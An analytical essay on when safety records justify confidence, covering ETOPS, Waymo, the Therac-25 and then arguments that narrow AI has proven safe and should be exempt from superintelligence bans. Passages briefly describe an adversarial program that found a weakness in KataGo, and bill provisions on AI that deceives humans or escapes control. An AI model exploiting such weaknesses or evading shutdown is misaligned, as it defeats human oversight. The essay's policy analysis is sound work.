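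The housing boom also improved the data that lenders used to justify their lending. Easier credit raised prices, so borrowers in trouble could sell or refinance instead of defaulting. The FSA wrote that rising prices made lower lending standards "appear costless" for a time. New subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. TEPCO's confidence in its 400 quiet years left the plant exposed but did not affect the size of the tsunami, whereas lenders who trusted their calm years helped push up the prices that later fell, and by then they had far more money at stake.

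## When a safe record does justify confidence

People study the O-rings, the foam and the tsunami calculations because disasters followed them. A joint that leaks a little for thirty years and does no harm rarely gets a public inquiry. A critic could therefore accept every fact in these histories and still reject the lesson, because many organizations tolerate anomalies and never have a disaster.

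### Cases chosen by their outcome

Suppose 1,000 organizations run dangerous machinery, and 900 of them have accepted some anomaly in it. Ten suffer a disaster, nine from the 900 and one from the other 100. The risk is 1 percent in both groups, so accepting an anomaly made no difference. But an investigator who studies only the ten disasters will find that nine of them followed an accepted anomaly, and may well blame the acceptance. Studying the 990 organizations that had no disaster would correct the mistake, but few people have a reason to investigate them. Cherry's *Challenger* uses the O-ring data, in which the undamaged flights revealed the effect of cold, as a classroom example of a similar mistake.

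Knowing the outcome can also make the warnings look clearer than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this hindsight bias in 1975 with an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas. According to the forum post *Hindsight bias*, four groups of students were each told that the war had ended in a different way, and a fifth group was not told the ending. The students then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been. Those who were told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than the fifth group did. Unlike outcome bias, hindsight bias concerns whether anyone could have seen the result coming.

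The effect may be less reliable than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, lists one successful attempt, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

Fischhoff took inspiration from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, he recalls that people blamed the Navy commander there for missing signals that were "buried in noise." TEPCO's 15.7-meter tsunami estimate now stands out from the company's lower ones in the same way. So does the O-ring joint from the many other risks accepted on the shuttle.

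Some comparisons do exist. The nuclear plants at Onagawa and Tokai Daini were hit by the same tsunami as Fukushima Daiichi and shut down safely. The airline study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley included a whole industry's ordinary years, but it measured how airlines learned from near misses, not how often an accepted anomaly ends in a crash. To measure that, a researcher would have to choose organizations before their outcomes were known, record which anomalies each one accepted and why, and then wait, possibly for decades, because disasters are rare.

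Without such a study, the disaster histories cannot show how dangerous it usually is to accept an anomaly, but they can show that particular arguments were bad. For example, the shuttle's record would have been too short to support its managers' confidence even if Challenger had landed safely.

### Fine-tuning

Engineers also have to learn from use, because no analysis or test reproduces everything that happens in service. A delivery company might service its vans every 10,000 miles, find little wear, and extend the interval to 11,000 miles and then 12,000. Each change is based on real evidence and saves money. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, called such adjustments fine-tuning. They argued that it arises when engineers and managers with partly conflicting goals try to learn from experience, and that it lowers the chance of success and continues until there is a serious failure.

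A safe record can understate the risk when safety margins are shrinking. Suppose the first use of a system carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, and after each success its owners trim the margin enough to raise the risk by a tenth. The chance of a disaster within 45 uses is then about even, compared with 4 percent if the margin had stayed the same. After 44 successes, Laplace's rule puts the risk of the next use at 2.2 percent, but the true risk is 6.6 percent. The estimate falls with every success while the true risk rises.

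Owners can avoid this by checking how much safety margin remains before reducing it. Aviation regulators did so when they let twin-engine airliners fly farther from land.

### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but if the second also fails over the ocean, it has nowhere to land. US rules required such planes to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at single-engine speed, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed more. Airlines wanted exceptions because they made shorter routes possible, which saves fuel. These exceptions became known as ETOPS, which now stands for extended operations. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, up to 120 minutes in 1985 and up to 180 in 1988.

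The FAA based these steps on the rate at which engines shut down in flight. Each combination of airplane and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide before it could qualify. The thresholds below come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* and *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*.

| Longest diversion allowed | Worldwide shutdown rate required for approval, per 1,000 engine-hours | Rate at which an airline must review its operations |
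|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, with fixes that would bring it to 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The table omits a special allowance for the North Pacific. The 1988 guidance also normally required an airline to have a year's experience with the airplane and engine before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 before it could go to 180. For flights more than 240 minutes from an airport, the FAA's current *Appendix P to Part 121* requires the airline to have two years' experience at 180 minutes or more, including at least one year at 240.

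Single engine shutdowns happen often enough for airlines to measure their rate, but double failures are too rare for that. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a ten-hour flight with two engines has a 1 in 2,500 chance of losing one. If that always happened three hours from an airport, the chance of losing the other on the way there would be about 1 in 17,000. Multiplying the two gives one double failure in about 42 million flights. To confirm a rate that low from double failures alone, airlines would need about 125 million flights without one.

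This multiplication assumes that the engines fail independently, and in 2018 the FAA found reason to doubt that for some Boeing 787s. Several of their Rolls-Royce engines had failed within a year, and inspectors had found many cracked blades. Some compressor blades vibrated heavily at high thrust. When one engine stops, the crew runs the other at high thrust, so the first failure would have made the second more likely. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) took effect on publication, without the usual prior public comment. It cut the limit for these planes from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018).

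The minimum of 250,000 engine-hours is not a strict test by itself. An engine that just meets the rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours over that time has shut down five times, and the 95 percent interval around that count runs from roughly 0.006 to 0.047 per 1,000 hours. The FAA also requires manufacturers to list every shutdown and every loss of thrust control, including those where the engine kept running. They must generally show an effective fix for each cause. The FAA may waive this requirement if they cannot find a cause or a workable fix, or if the worldwide rate is already low enough.

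After approval, airlines must report such events within 96 hours and investigate them. If an airline's rate passes the limit in the last column of the table, it has 30 days to report what it found. The FAA does not withdraw permission because of a high rate alone, since chance strongly affects the rates of small fleets. Ten twin-engine planes flying ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year, so a single shutdown gives them a rate of 0.014. But if the FAA finds that several shutdowns share a cause or come from a systemic problem in the airline's program, it may shorten the permitted distance or revoke the approval until the airline corrects the problem.

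Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell to 0.01 or lower, half of what the FAA had once considered the best the industry could achieve. The FAA credits its ETOPS requirements for much of the improvement, but it has an interest in that conclusion, and engines might have improved anyway. ETOPS is also famous because it worked, so choosing it as an example selects for success.

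When the FAA proposed extending some of its rules for twin-engine planes to planes with three or four engines, operators objected that 35 years of safe flying showed the rules were unnecessary. The FAA replied in 2007 that conditions had changed. More flights crossed polar and other remote regions, and the US military had abandoned diversion airports such as those at Adak and Wake Island. Planes also divert for fires, medical emergencies and loss of cabin pressure, which extra engines do not prevent. But the FAA accepted part of the operators' argument and dropped the special maintenance program for planes with more than two engines, because their engines were already reliable and the planes had extra ones.

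### Waymo's driverless miles

Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco Bay and Atlanta areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The human crash rates come from police reports in the same areas, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most.

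| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use a simpler calculation than those in Waymo's charts and treat the human rates as exact, which makes little difference because those rates are based on billions of miles. Crashes are counted regardless of who was at fault.

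The data come from Waymo, but federal rules require the company to report these crashes, and anyone can download the figures. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles.

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is not a high standard. A study with the insurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo with recent car models. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. The benefit varies by crash type, with injury crashes falling by 96 percent at intersections but by only 48 percent in front-to-rear collisions.

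Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have about 2.7 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and the chance of having none would be about 7 percent. So even if Waymo had had no fatal crashes, its record would not quite meet the usual 5 percent standard for showing that it was better than human drivers.

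The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely but not certain, because a driving system could have a rare fault that usually kills. Waymo has also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are good evidence about human mistakes, but they cannot reveal errors that only a machine would make.

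The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so its cars drove about 50 million miles, nearly a fifth of the total, in the following three months. Most of the record is therefore weak evidence about a fault introduced in the newest release. Unlike one driver's bad habits, such a fault would also be present in every car running that release. Waymo answers that it tests each release against set criteria before using it, and that it uses the crash figures to check those tests. That is the right arrangement, although Waymo sets the criteria itself.

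Waymo's record covers only the conditions its cars have driven in. The cities in the record get little snow, and the published comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven only limited miles. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts also pointed out that the cars were restricted to urban roads Waymo had mapped in advance.

### The Therac-25

Software with a good reputation on one machine can be unsafe on another. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, killing or seriously injuring patients. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, traced part of the problem to two older machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20.

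In both older machines, the computer only added convenience to equipment that could work without it. Both machines also had interlocks, hardware that prevents the beam from coming on when the settings are unsafe. AECL reused some of the older software in the Therac-25 but left out some of the interlocks, relying on the computer instead. After two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, investigators found the same software error in the Therac-20, where nobody had recognized it because the interlocks had prevented injuries. The Therac-20's record was good evidence that the software was safe with those interlocks, but not that it was safe without them.

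A second error shows how a fault could survive long use. While an operator prepared a treatment, the Therac-25's program repeatedly checked whether a part that shapes the beam was in position. On each pass, it added one to a counter that could go no higher than 255. The program treated zero as a sign that no check was needed, so it skipped the check on every 256th pass, when the counter rolled over to zero. In January 1987, an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment, and the patient received an overdose.

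AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis of the machine, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. AECL's quality manager later told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, which turned out to mean 2,700 hours of use. By the rule of three, even 2,700 hours without a failure could not rule out one failure in every 900 hours. After the accidents, AECL assumed one software failure in 10,000 hours in a new analysis and justified the figure by the software's past performance, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*.

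The clean record that AECL described to hospitals was also false. In February 1986, after the clinic in Yakima reported a suspected overdose, AECL replied that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred. But a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, had notified AECL of an accident the previous July, which the company first blamed on a faulty switch, and a patient in Georgia had already sued. A clinic that relied on AECL's answer would have reasoned sensibly from a record that left out the accidents.

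In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. One of the agency's directors was not convinced that fixing the known errors would be enough. AECL then added hardware that could stop an overdose whatever the software did. In Leveson and Turner's view, safety is a quality of the whole system in which software is used, not of the software itself.

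### What makes a record trustworthy

To estimate a failure rate, people must count uses as well as failures, and the uses must include the conditions that matter. Airlines count engine-hours and Waymo counts miles. NASA had an exact count of shuttle flights, but no earlier launch had been as cold as Challenger's last.

Operators also need to count the smaller events that can lead to a disaster. A double engine failure starts with a single shutdown, so engineers learn about the rare event by counting the more common one. Waymo must report even light contact between vehicles, and in 41 percent of its reported crashes the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. The Therac-25 accidents show why someone outside the company should be able to see the count. For some hazards, such as the tsunami at Fukushima, a plant's own record may contain no smaller events to count, so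 the operator needs other evidence and physical protection.

When a system changes, its owners need a new argument that the changed part is safe. An airline with ETOPS approval must submit any substantial change in its maintenance or training procedures to the FAA and wait for the review to finish before putting it into effect. Boeing's 777 had no service record when the FAA introduced another way to qualify. Manufacturers could earn approval by showing that they had removed the flaws found in their earlier planes and by testing the new engines and systems rigorously. They then had to track and fix problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. This route doesn't require a clean record at the start, although engineers use experience with older planes to decide what to look for.

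Small steps limit the harm if the argument is wrong, but NASA also moved in small steps, and it loosened its standard as the O-ring damage got worse. The FAA tightened its standard as the risk increased. To be allowed to fly more than three hours from an airport, a plane needed an engine shutdown rate at most one-fifth of the rate accepted for two hours.

Finally, people should decide in advance what result would make them stop, and leave the decision to stop to someone who does not benefit from continuing. NASA's launch constraint on the O-rings was such a limit, but Mulloy could waive it for his own project. The FAA's limits also leave room for judgment, because a high shutdown rate leads first to an investigation. But the FAA does not run the airlines it restricts, and it shortened the 787's routes on the evidence of failed engines and cracked blades.

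## The claim that narrow AI has proven safe

Most people who want to ban or limit the most advanced AI want to keep the rest, including programs that read medical scans, filter junk mail or predict the shapes of proteins. One reason for treating these systems differently is that people have used them for a long time and nothing terrible has happened. Written out, the argument is:

1. Narrow AI systems, some of them better than any human at their task, have been in use for decades.
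2. None of them has caused a catastrophe.
3. Future narrow systems will be like them in the ways that matter.
4. So narrow AI is safe enough to exempt from limits on advanced AI.

This applies the argument from a safe record to a whole class of systems. Anyone can check the first two premises, which are about the past, but the third is about the future and needs separate evidence.

### Who makes the argument

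The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 that would exempt narrow AI do not fully spell out the argument that its good record shows it is safe. Their supporters emphasize other reasons.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told Reuters in November 2025 that the company would build specialist models that outperform people while posing virtually no existential risk. His examples included improving battery storage and developing molecules. He explained the choice by saying he doubted that anyone could control a machine that acts on its own and improves itself.

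The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with others, have called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably." A draft Senate bill from the Office of Bernie Sanders (2026), which would halt the building of AI data centers, quotes their call. The proposed ban places the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence, but not on builders of narrow systems. That is reasonable only if there is already some reason to think narrow systems are safe.

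According to *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a description from the office of Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, the bill focuses on the chance that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than on AI "as a tool in human hands." The description also calls AI a powerful tool for both good and bad actors, so Sherman leaves tools out because they are a different problem, and does not call them safe.

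In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more directly from experience. They expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal by forecasters who expect much faster change, quotes them at length. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and they think safety is a major reason. They cite a tool from the medical software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use the record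 of narrow AI to explain why careful institutions hesitate to adopt it, which is nearly the opposite of premise 2.

### How the US bill treats narrow systems

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their stated purpose is to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control" (Office of Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

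Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A chess program does not meet the first definition because it is narrow, or the second because it can only choose chess moves. The summary does not mention narrow AI, its record, or any safe harbor (a rule exempting a class of systems from a restriction). The ban does not apply to narrow systems simply because they do not fit the definition.

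The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Casar said this would not stop all AI and that he hoped for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Another part of the bill could cover some narrow systems. It would prohibit any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as traits that could lead to superintelligence. They include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Read literally, the first covers a poker program that bluffs, and the second covers a junk mail filter that retrains itself on new messages. A court might exempt both because neither could lead to superintelligence. It would be harder to exempt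 a program that designs toxic molecules, however narrow it was.

In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do instead of the harm they have done. He is defending the leading general-purpose models, but his objection treats past harm as the proper test for a ban, which would exempt any system with a clean record. Sanders and Casar reject that test and want to ban systems before they cause harm, because they fear the harm would be irreversible.

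*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government declined. A ministerial answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (UK Parliament, 2026), describes the government's usual approach, in which existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use. So the medical regulator would still oversee a narrow medical program that fell outside a ban like Sobel's. This makes step 4 easier to defend, since exempting narrow AI from limits on advanced AI need not exempt it from other regulation.

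### Two arguments that do not need a record

People often run the argument from a safe record together with two others that reach a similar conclusion.

One argument is that narrow systems are safe by construction because their scope is limited. A Go program takes in a board position and puts out a move, and no move can hurt anyone. This argument doesn't depend on the program's track record. Its weakness is that a narrow task can have wide effects. An automated trading program may only send orders to an exchange, but enough bad orders can bring down a market. The Therac-25's software also had a limited job, controlling a beam of radiation, and its errors contributed to fatal overdoses.

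The other argument is only that narrow systems are safer than general ones. This may well be true, and it is a good reason to regulate general systems first or more strictly. But we can't tell from this comparison how safe either kind is. If general systems had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period and narrow ones had a 1 percent chance, the narrow ones would be ten times safer but still far too dangerous to ignore.

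The claim that narrow AI has proven safe and the claim that a system is safe by construction need different evidence. Years of use support the first, while the second requires examining what the system is connected to. A supporter of an exemption can switch between the two without noticing. If asked for the accident statistics of trading programs, a supporter may answer that such programs cannot want anything, which may be true but is about how they are built rather than their safety record.

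### Aguirre's chainsaw

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed one of the more detailed plans for banning some AI and keeping the rest. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes dangerous AI by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He would ban systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans.

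Aguirre's legal proposals follow from the same properties. Developers of systems high in all three would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Safe harbors from that liability would encourage companies to build limited, controllable systems instead, and more specialized systems would face lighter oversight. Because the safe harbor is meant to encourage a certain kind of system, a new product with no record could qualify.

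*Engineering the future*, the chapter on permitted systems in Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, lists those he considers least problematic. They include an auction bidding program, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which he calls "capable but narrow and very controllable." He considers systems with two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability) riskier and writes that they "will require major efforts to manage." A narrow system falls into this group if it is both highly capable and autonomous, as a superhuman trading program would be.

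Aguirre claims only that the systems he would permit are not inherently unsafe, and illustrates the difference with a chainsaw and a pet tiger. A chainsaw can cut off a leg if its user slips or the chain breaks, but a careful user can guard against both, whereas a tiger has purposes of its own. He lists scams, manipulation and addictive social media feeds among the risks of the permitted tools, and his answer to whether society can manage them is "a clear...maybe."

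Aguirre wants autonomous systems to come with a guarantee that limits what they can do. He defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of something happening "and a reason to believe that number." Engineers in other dangerous fields already publish such figures, including the average time between failures, along with the evidence for them. A clean record can be used to estimate the probability of failure, or at least an upper bound on it, but trusting the estimate requires knowing how the system works and whether past uses tested it. NASA's managers put the shuttle's risk of failure at 1 in 100,000 without good evidence.

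Aguirre's preferred reason is a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut a program down. In 2025 engineers could write such proofs for short programs and simple properties. A proof would cover only the property it proves. In August 2012 faulty trading software cost the US firm Knight Capital more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The firm could shut the software down, but it took that long to work out what was wrong.

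### What is in the record

The length of the record depends on what counts as AI. Aguirre defines an AI system as one that learns from data or experience to do a task, without explicit instructions. He dates narrow systems that beat humans at games and at recognizing images and speech to around 2015. On that definition, superhuman narrow AI has existed for about a decade, so "decades" in premise 1 is an exaggeration. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on fast search and chess knowledge that its programmers put in by hand.

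A looser definition, which covers any program that does a skilled job, makes the record much longer, since aircraft have had autopilots for over a century. But that record also includes failures. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic flight control function repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty sensor readings. In May 2010 one fund's program sold $4.1 billion of stock index futures at a rate set without regard to price. Other programs traded in response, and US share prices fell by about another 5 percent in minutes before rebounding almost as quickly.

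None of those programs learned from data, so a defender of narrow AI can fairly exclude them. But the defender then also has to exclude the century of autopilots, most trading software, and many of the 50 or so predictive systems that Narayanan and Kapoor found, which use simple regressions that count as AI only under a broad definition.

The remaining systems are impressive but mostly harmless. The best-known ones are game players, which now beat the best humans at Go, chess and poker and have beaten champion pilots at drone racing. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and a public database holds more than 200 million of its predictions. Recommendation systems choose what billions of people see on social media and video sites.

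Even in games, narrow AI had faults that its record did not reveal. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any professional. He slowly encircled one of the program's groups of stones while making distracting moves elsewhere. Researchers had found the weakness by training another program to look for one. By then Go programs had been beating professionals for about seven years. The flaw led only to lost games, but a few more years of ordinary play might not have exposed it, because a good human player would not normally try this tactic.

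In 2022 researchers at the US company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported a more alarming experiment with a narrow system. They had reversed the goal of their drug discovery software so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them, and making a nerve agent takes skill and materials that the software cannot supply. Nobody was hurt, so the experiment does not count against premise 2.

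### Who counts the uses

Most narrow AI has no public usage count comparable to the airlines' engine-hours or Waymo's miles, and the right unit is not obvious. For AlphaFold, the relevant exposure is how often someone relied on a prediction where an error could have been dangerous, rather than the total of 200 million predictions.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news reports about AI into incidents, in which a system caused harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. One entry, *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), concerns the Sanders and Casar bill, so it records warnings and a legislative proposal, not the failure of a particular system. A monitor built on news can show that certain kinds of harm happen but not how often, because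 it does not count the uses that went well and misses harm that no reporter notices. For example, when the Epic tool failed to flag a patient who then died, the death would have been recorded as sepsis, not as a failure of the tool.

Counting by years at least gives a definite figure. If superhuman narrow AI has gone ten years without a catastrophe, the calculation behind the rule of three excludes only annual risks above 26 percent. With a looser definition of AI and a thirty-year record, that bound would fall to about 10 percent. These bounds are crude because AI systems and their uses multiplied over the period, so an early year is weaker evidence than a recent one.

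A count of safe decisions is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose narrow systems have made a trillion decisions without a catastrophe and will make another trillion next year. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per decision is 3 in a trillion, which allows for about three catastrophes next year. Most of the past decisions would also be ones that could not have caused a catastrophe, such as which song to play next.

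### What counts as a catastrophe

Whether Premise 2 is true depends on where its defender sets the threshold for catastrophe. If a catastrophe means the disempowerment of humanity, as in the Sanders and Casar definition, the premise is certainly true. But nothing else has disempowered humanity either, including general-purpose AI. At that threshold, the only reason the record gives for exempting narrow systems and restricting general ones is that narrow systems have been around longer.

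Roll Call reports that Sanders also worries about an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. No narrow system has caused anything like a pandemic. Chernobyl is a less clear standard, because the accident killed only about 30 people in the first months but drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. The 737 MAX crashes killed more than ten times as many people as Chernobyl did in those months, and premise 2 holds despite them only because the flight control function was not AI in Aguirre's sense.

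Harm spread over many people is even harder to judge. In 2018 United Nations investigators found that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in Myanmar, where the army's attacks had driven more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. Software ranked the posts that users saw, but people wrote the posts and soldiers carried out the attacks. The ranking was therefore at most one cause among several, and nobody has measured its contribution. The case is too uncertain to count as evidence of safety, even though a defender of premise 2 can say that narrow AI did not cause the catastrophe.

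The premise therefore holds for sudden disasters that killed many people and that a learning system plainly caused by itself. Avoiding such disasters is a real achievement for a widely used technology, but it supports a much smaller claim than "narrow AI has proven safe."

### Superhuman, autonomous and in charge of something dangerous

A safety record is strong evidence about powerful narrow systems only if it includes some that outperform people, act without a person approving each step, and control something that could do great harm. Few systems have done all three at once.

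| Systems | Better than people? | Acts without approval of each step? | Could one error do great harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, chess and poker programs | Yes | Yes, within the game | No |
| Protein structure prediction | Yes | No, scientists decide what to do with it | Not directly |
| Recommendation systems | At predicting clicks | Yes | Disputed |
| Risk scores in hospitals and courts | Often not | Usually no | To one person at a time |
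| Aircraft autopilots | At holding a steady course | Yes, with pilots watching | Yes |
| Automated trading | In speed | Yes | Yes, to a market |

The last two rows come closest, and most of the programs in them follow written rules instead of learning. After the 2010 crash, US regulators also required exchanges to halt trading in a share whose price moves too far too fast, so the later record of trading software partly reflects those halts. Driverless cars belong near this group too, but one crash can kill only a few people.

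The gap in the table exists because a learning system improves by making mistakes, and a game program can make millions of them without harming anyone. AI Futures Project quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but the cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them drive freely on the roads until they were safer. Narrow AI became superhuman first where mistakes did little harm, so its most impressive systems have had the least opportunity to cause a disaster.

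A defender could reply that this restraint is a reason for confidence, because hospitals, regulators and carmakers successfully kept learning systems away from dangerous jobs until they had tested them. That reflects well on the hospitals and regulators, but it is weaker evidence that the software is safe, and the confidence is justified only if users stay that careful. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to decide. ChatGPT is a general system, but a doctor could adopt a cheap narrow one in the same way.

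## Which features of the earlier inferences recur

The argument that narrow AI has proven safe depends most on its third premise, that future narrow systems will be like past ones in the ways that matter. NASA, TEPCO and the banks each made a similar assumption about their own records, and seven mistakes account for much of what went wrong. The table shows which of these mistakes people made before each of the four disasters, and which the argument about narrow AI repeats. "Partly" means the mistake took a weaker form, or only some of the people involved made it.

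| Mistake | Challenger | Columbia | Fukushima | 2008 crisis | Narrow AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses entered as successes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Limit reset to the last survived value | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Record too short or too calm for the hazard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record carried over to a changed system or use | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
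| Outside evidence set aside | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Burden of proof on those urging caution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Confidence that enlarges exposure | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

The two shuttle columns match closely, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that decisions about the foam and the O-rings had followed identical paths. However, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that draws this conclusion, so it is not an independent test of her account of Challenger.

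### Near misses and moving limits

Anyone who counts only catastrophes will count every lesser failure as a success. By that standard, the record stays clean despite the Flash Crash of May 2010, when trading programs worsened a fall in US share prices, and the deaths of three airmen in 2003, when US Patriot missile batteries mistook a British jet and an American one for missiles during the Iraq War and shot them down. The trading programs and the Patriot system followed written rules, so a defender of narrow AI can exclude them. But the Go program KataGo and the drug discovery software that proposed nerve agents did learn from data, and their failures would not be counted as catastrophes either.

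This is a weaker form of what NASA did, because nobody reviewed these events and used them to declare the next use safe. The Board notes that NASA did stop launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked metal parts, because engineers could see how those might destroy a shuttle. It was less clear to them how lost foam could do so. Similarly, a Go program's blind spot looks like a curiosity because it is hard to say what accident a similar flaw would cause in a more dangerous job.

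Fukushima Daiichi had no near miss of its own, but other plants did. A storm flooded two reactors at Blayais in France in 1999, and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 flooded seawater pumps at a plant in Madras. In 2007 an earthquake exceeded the design basis of another TEPCO plant. All the operating reactors shut down safely. Even Acton and Hibbs, who think the Fukushima accident was preventable, take this as a sign that plants' safety margins are probably sufficient for most events beyond the design basis. That may be true, but the Madras flood had also shown that a tsunami could reach a plant's seawater pumps.

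The argument about narrow AI repeats every mistake in the table except moving limits. NASA made that mistake with the turbine blades in the shuttle's engines, which it limited to 1,375 seconds of running time because that was when the earliest known crack was found. According to Feynman, inspectors had last looked at those blades at 1,100 seconds, so the crack could have formed at any point after that, and later experiments produced cracks at 1,150. Officials defended the limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking. The limit looked cautious because it was less than half of that time, but two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

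The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA's experience with foam and O-rings to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger deviation. TEPCO and the banks made a milder version of the mistake. TEPCO based its original tsunami limit on the largest wave recorded at a nearby gauge, and a VaR calculated from ranked past results cannot exceed the worst loss in its window. But TEPCO later raised its estimates instead of tolerating more damage.

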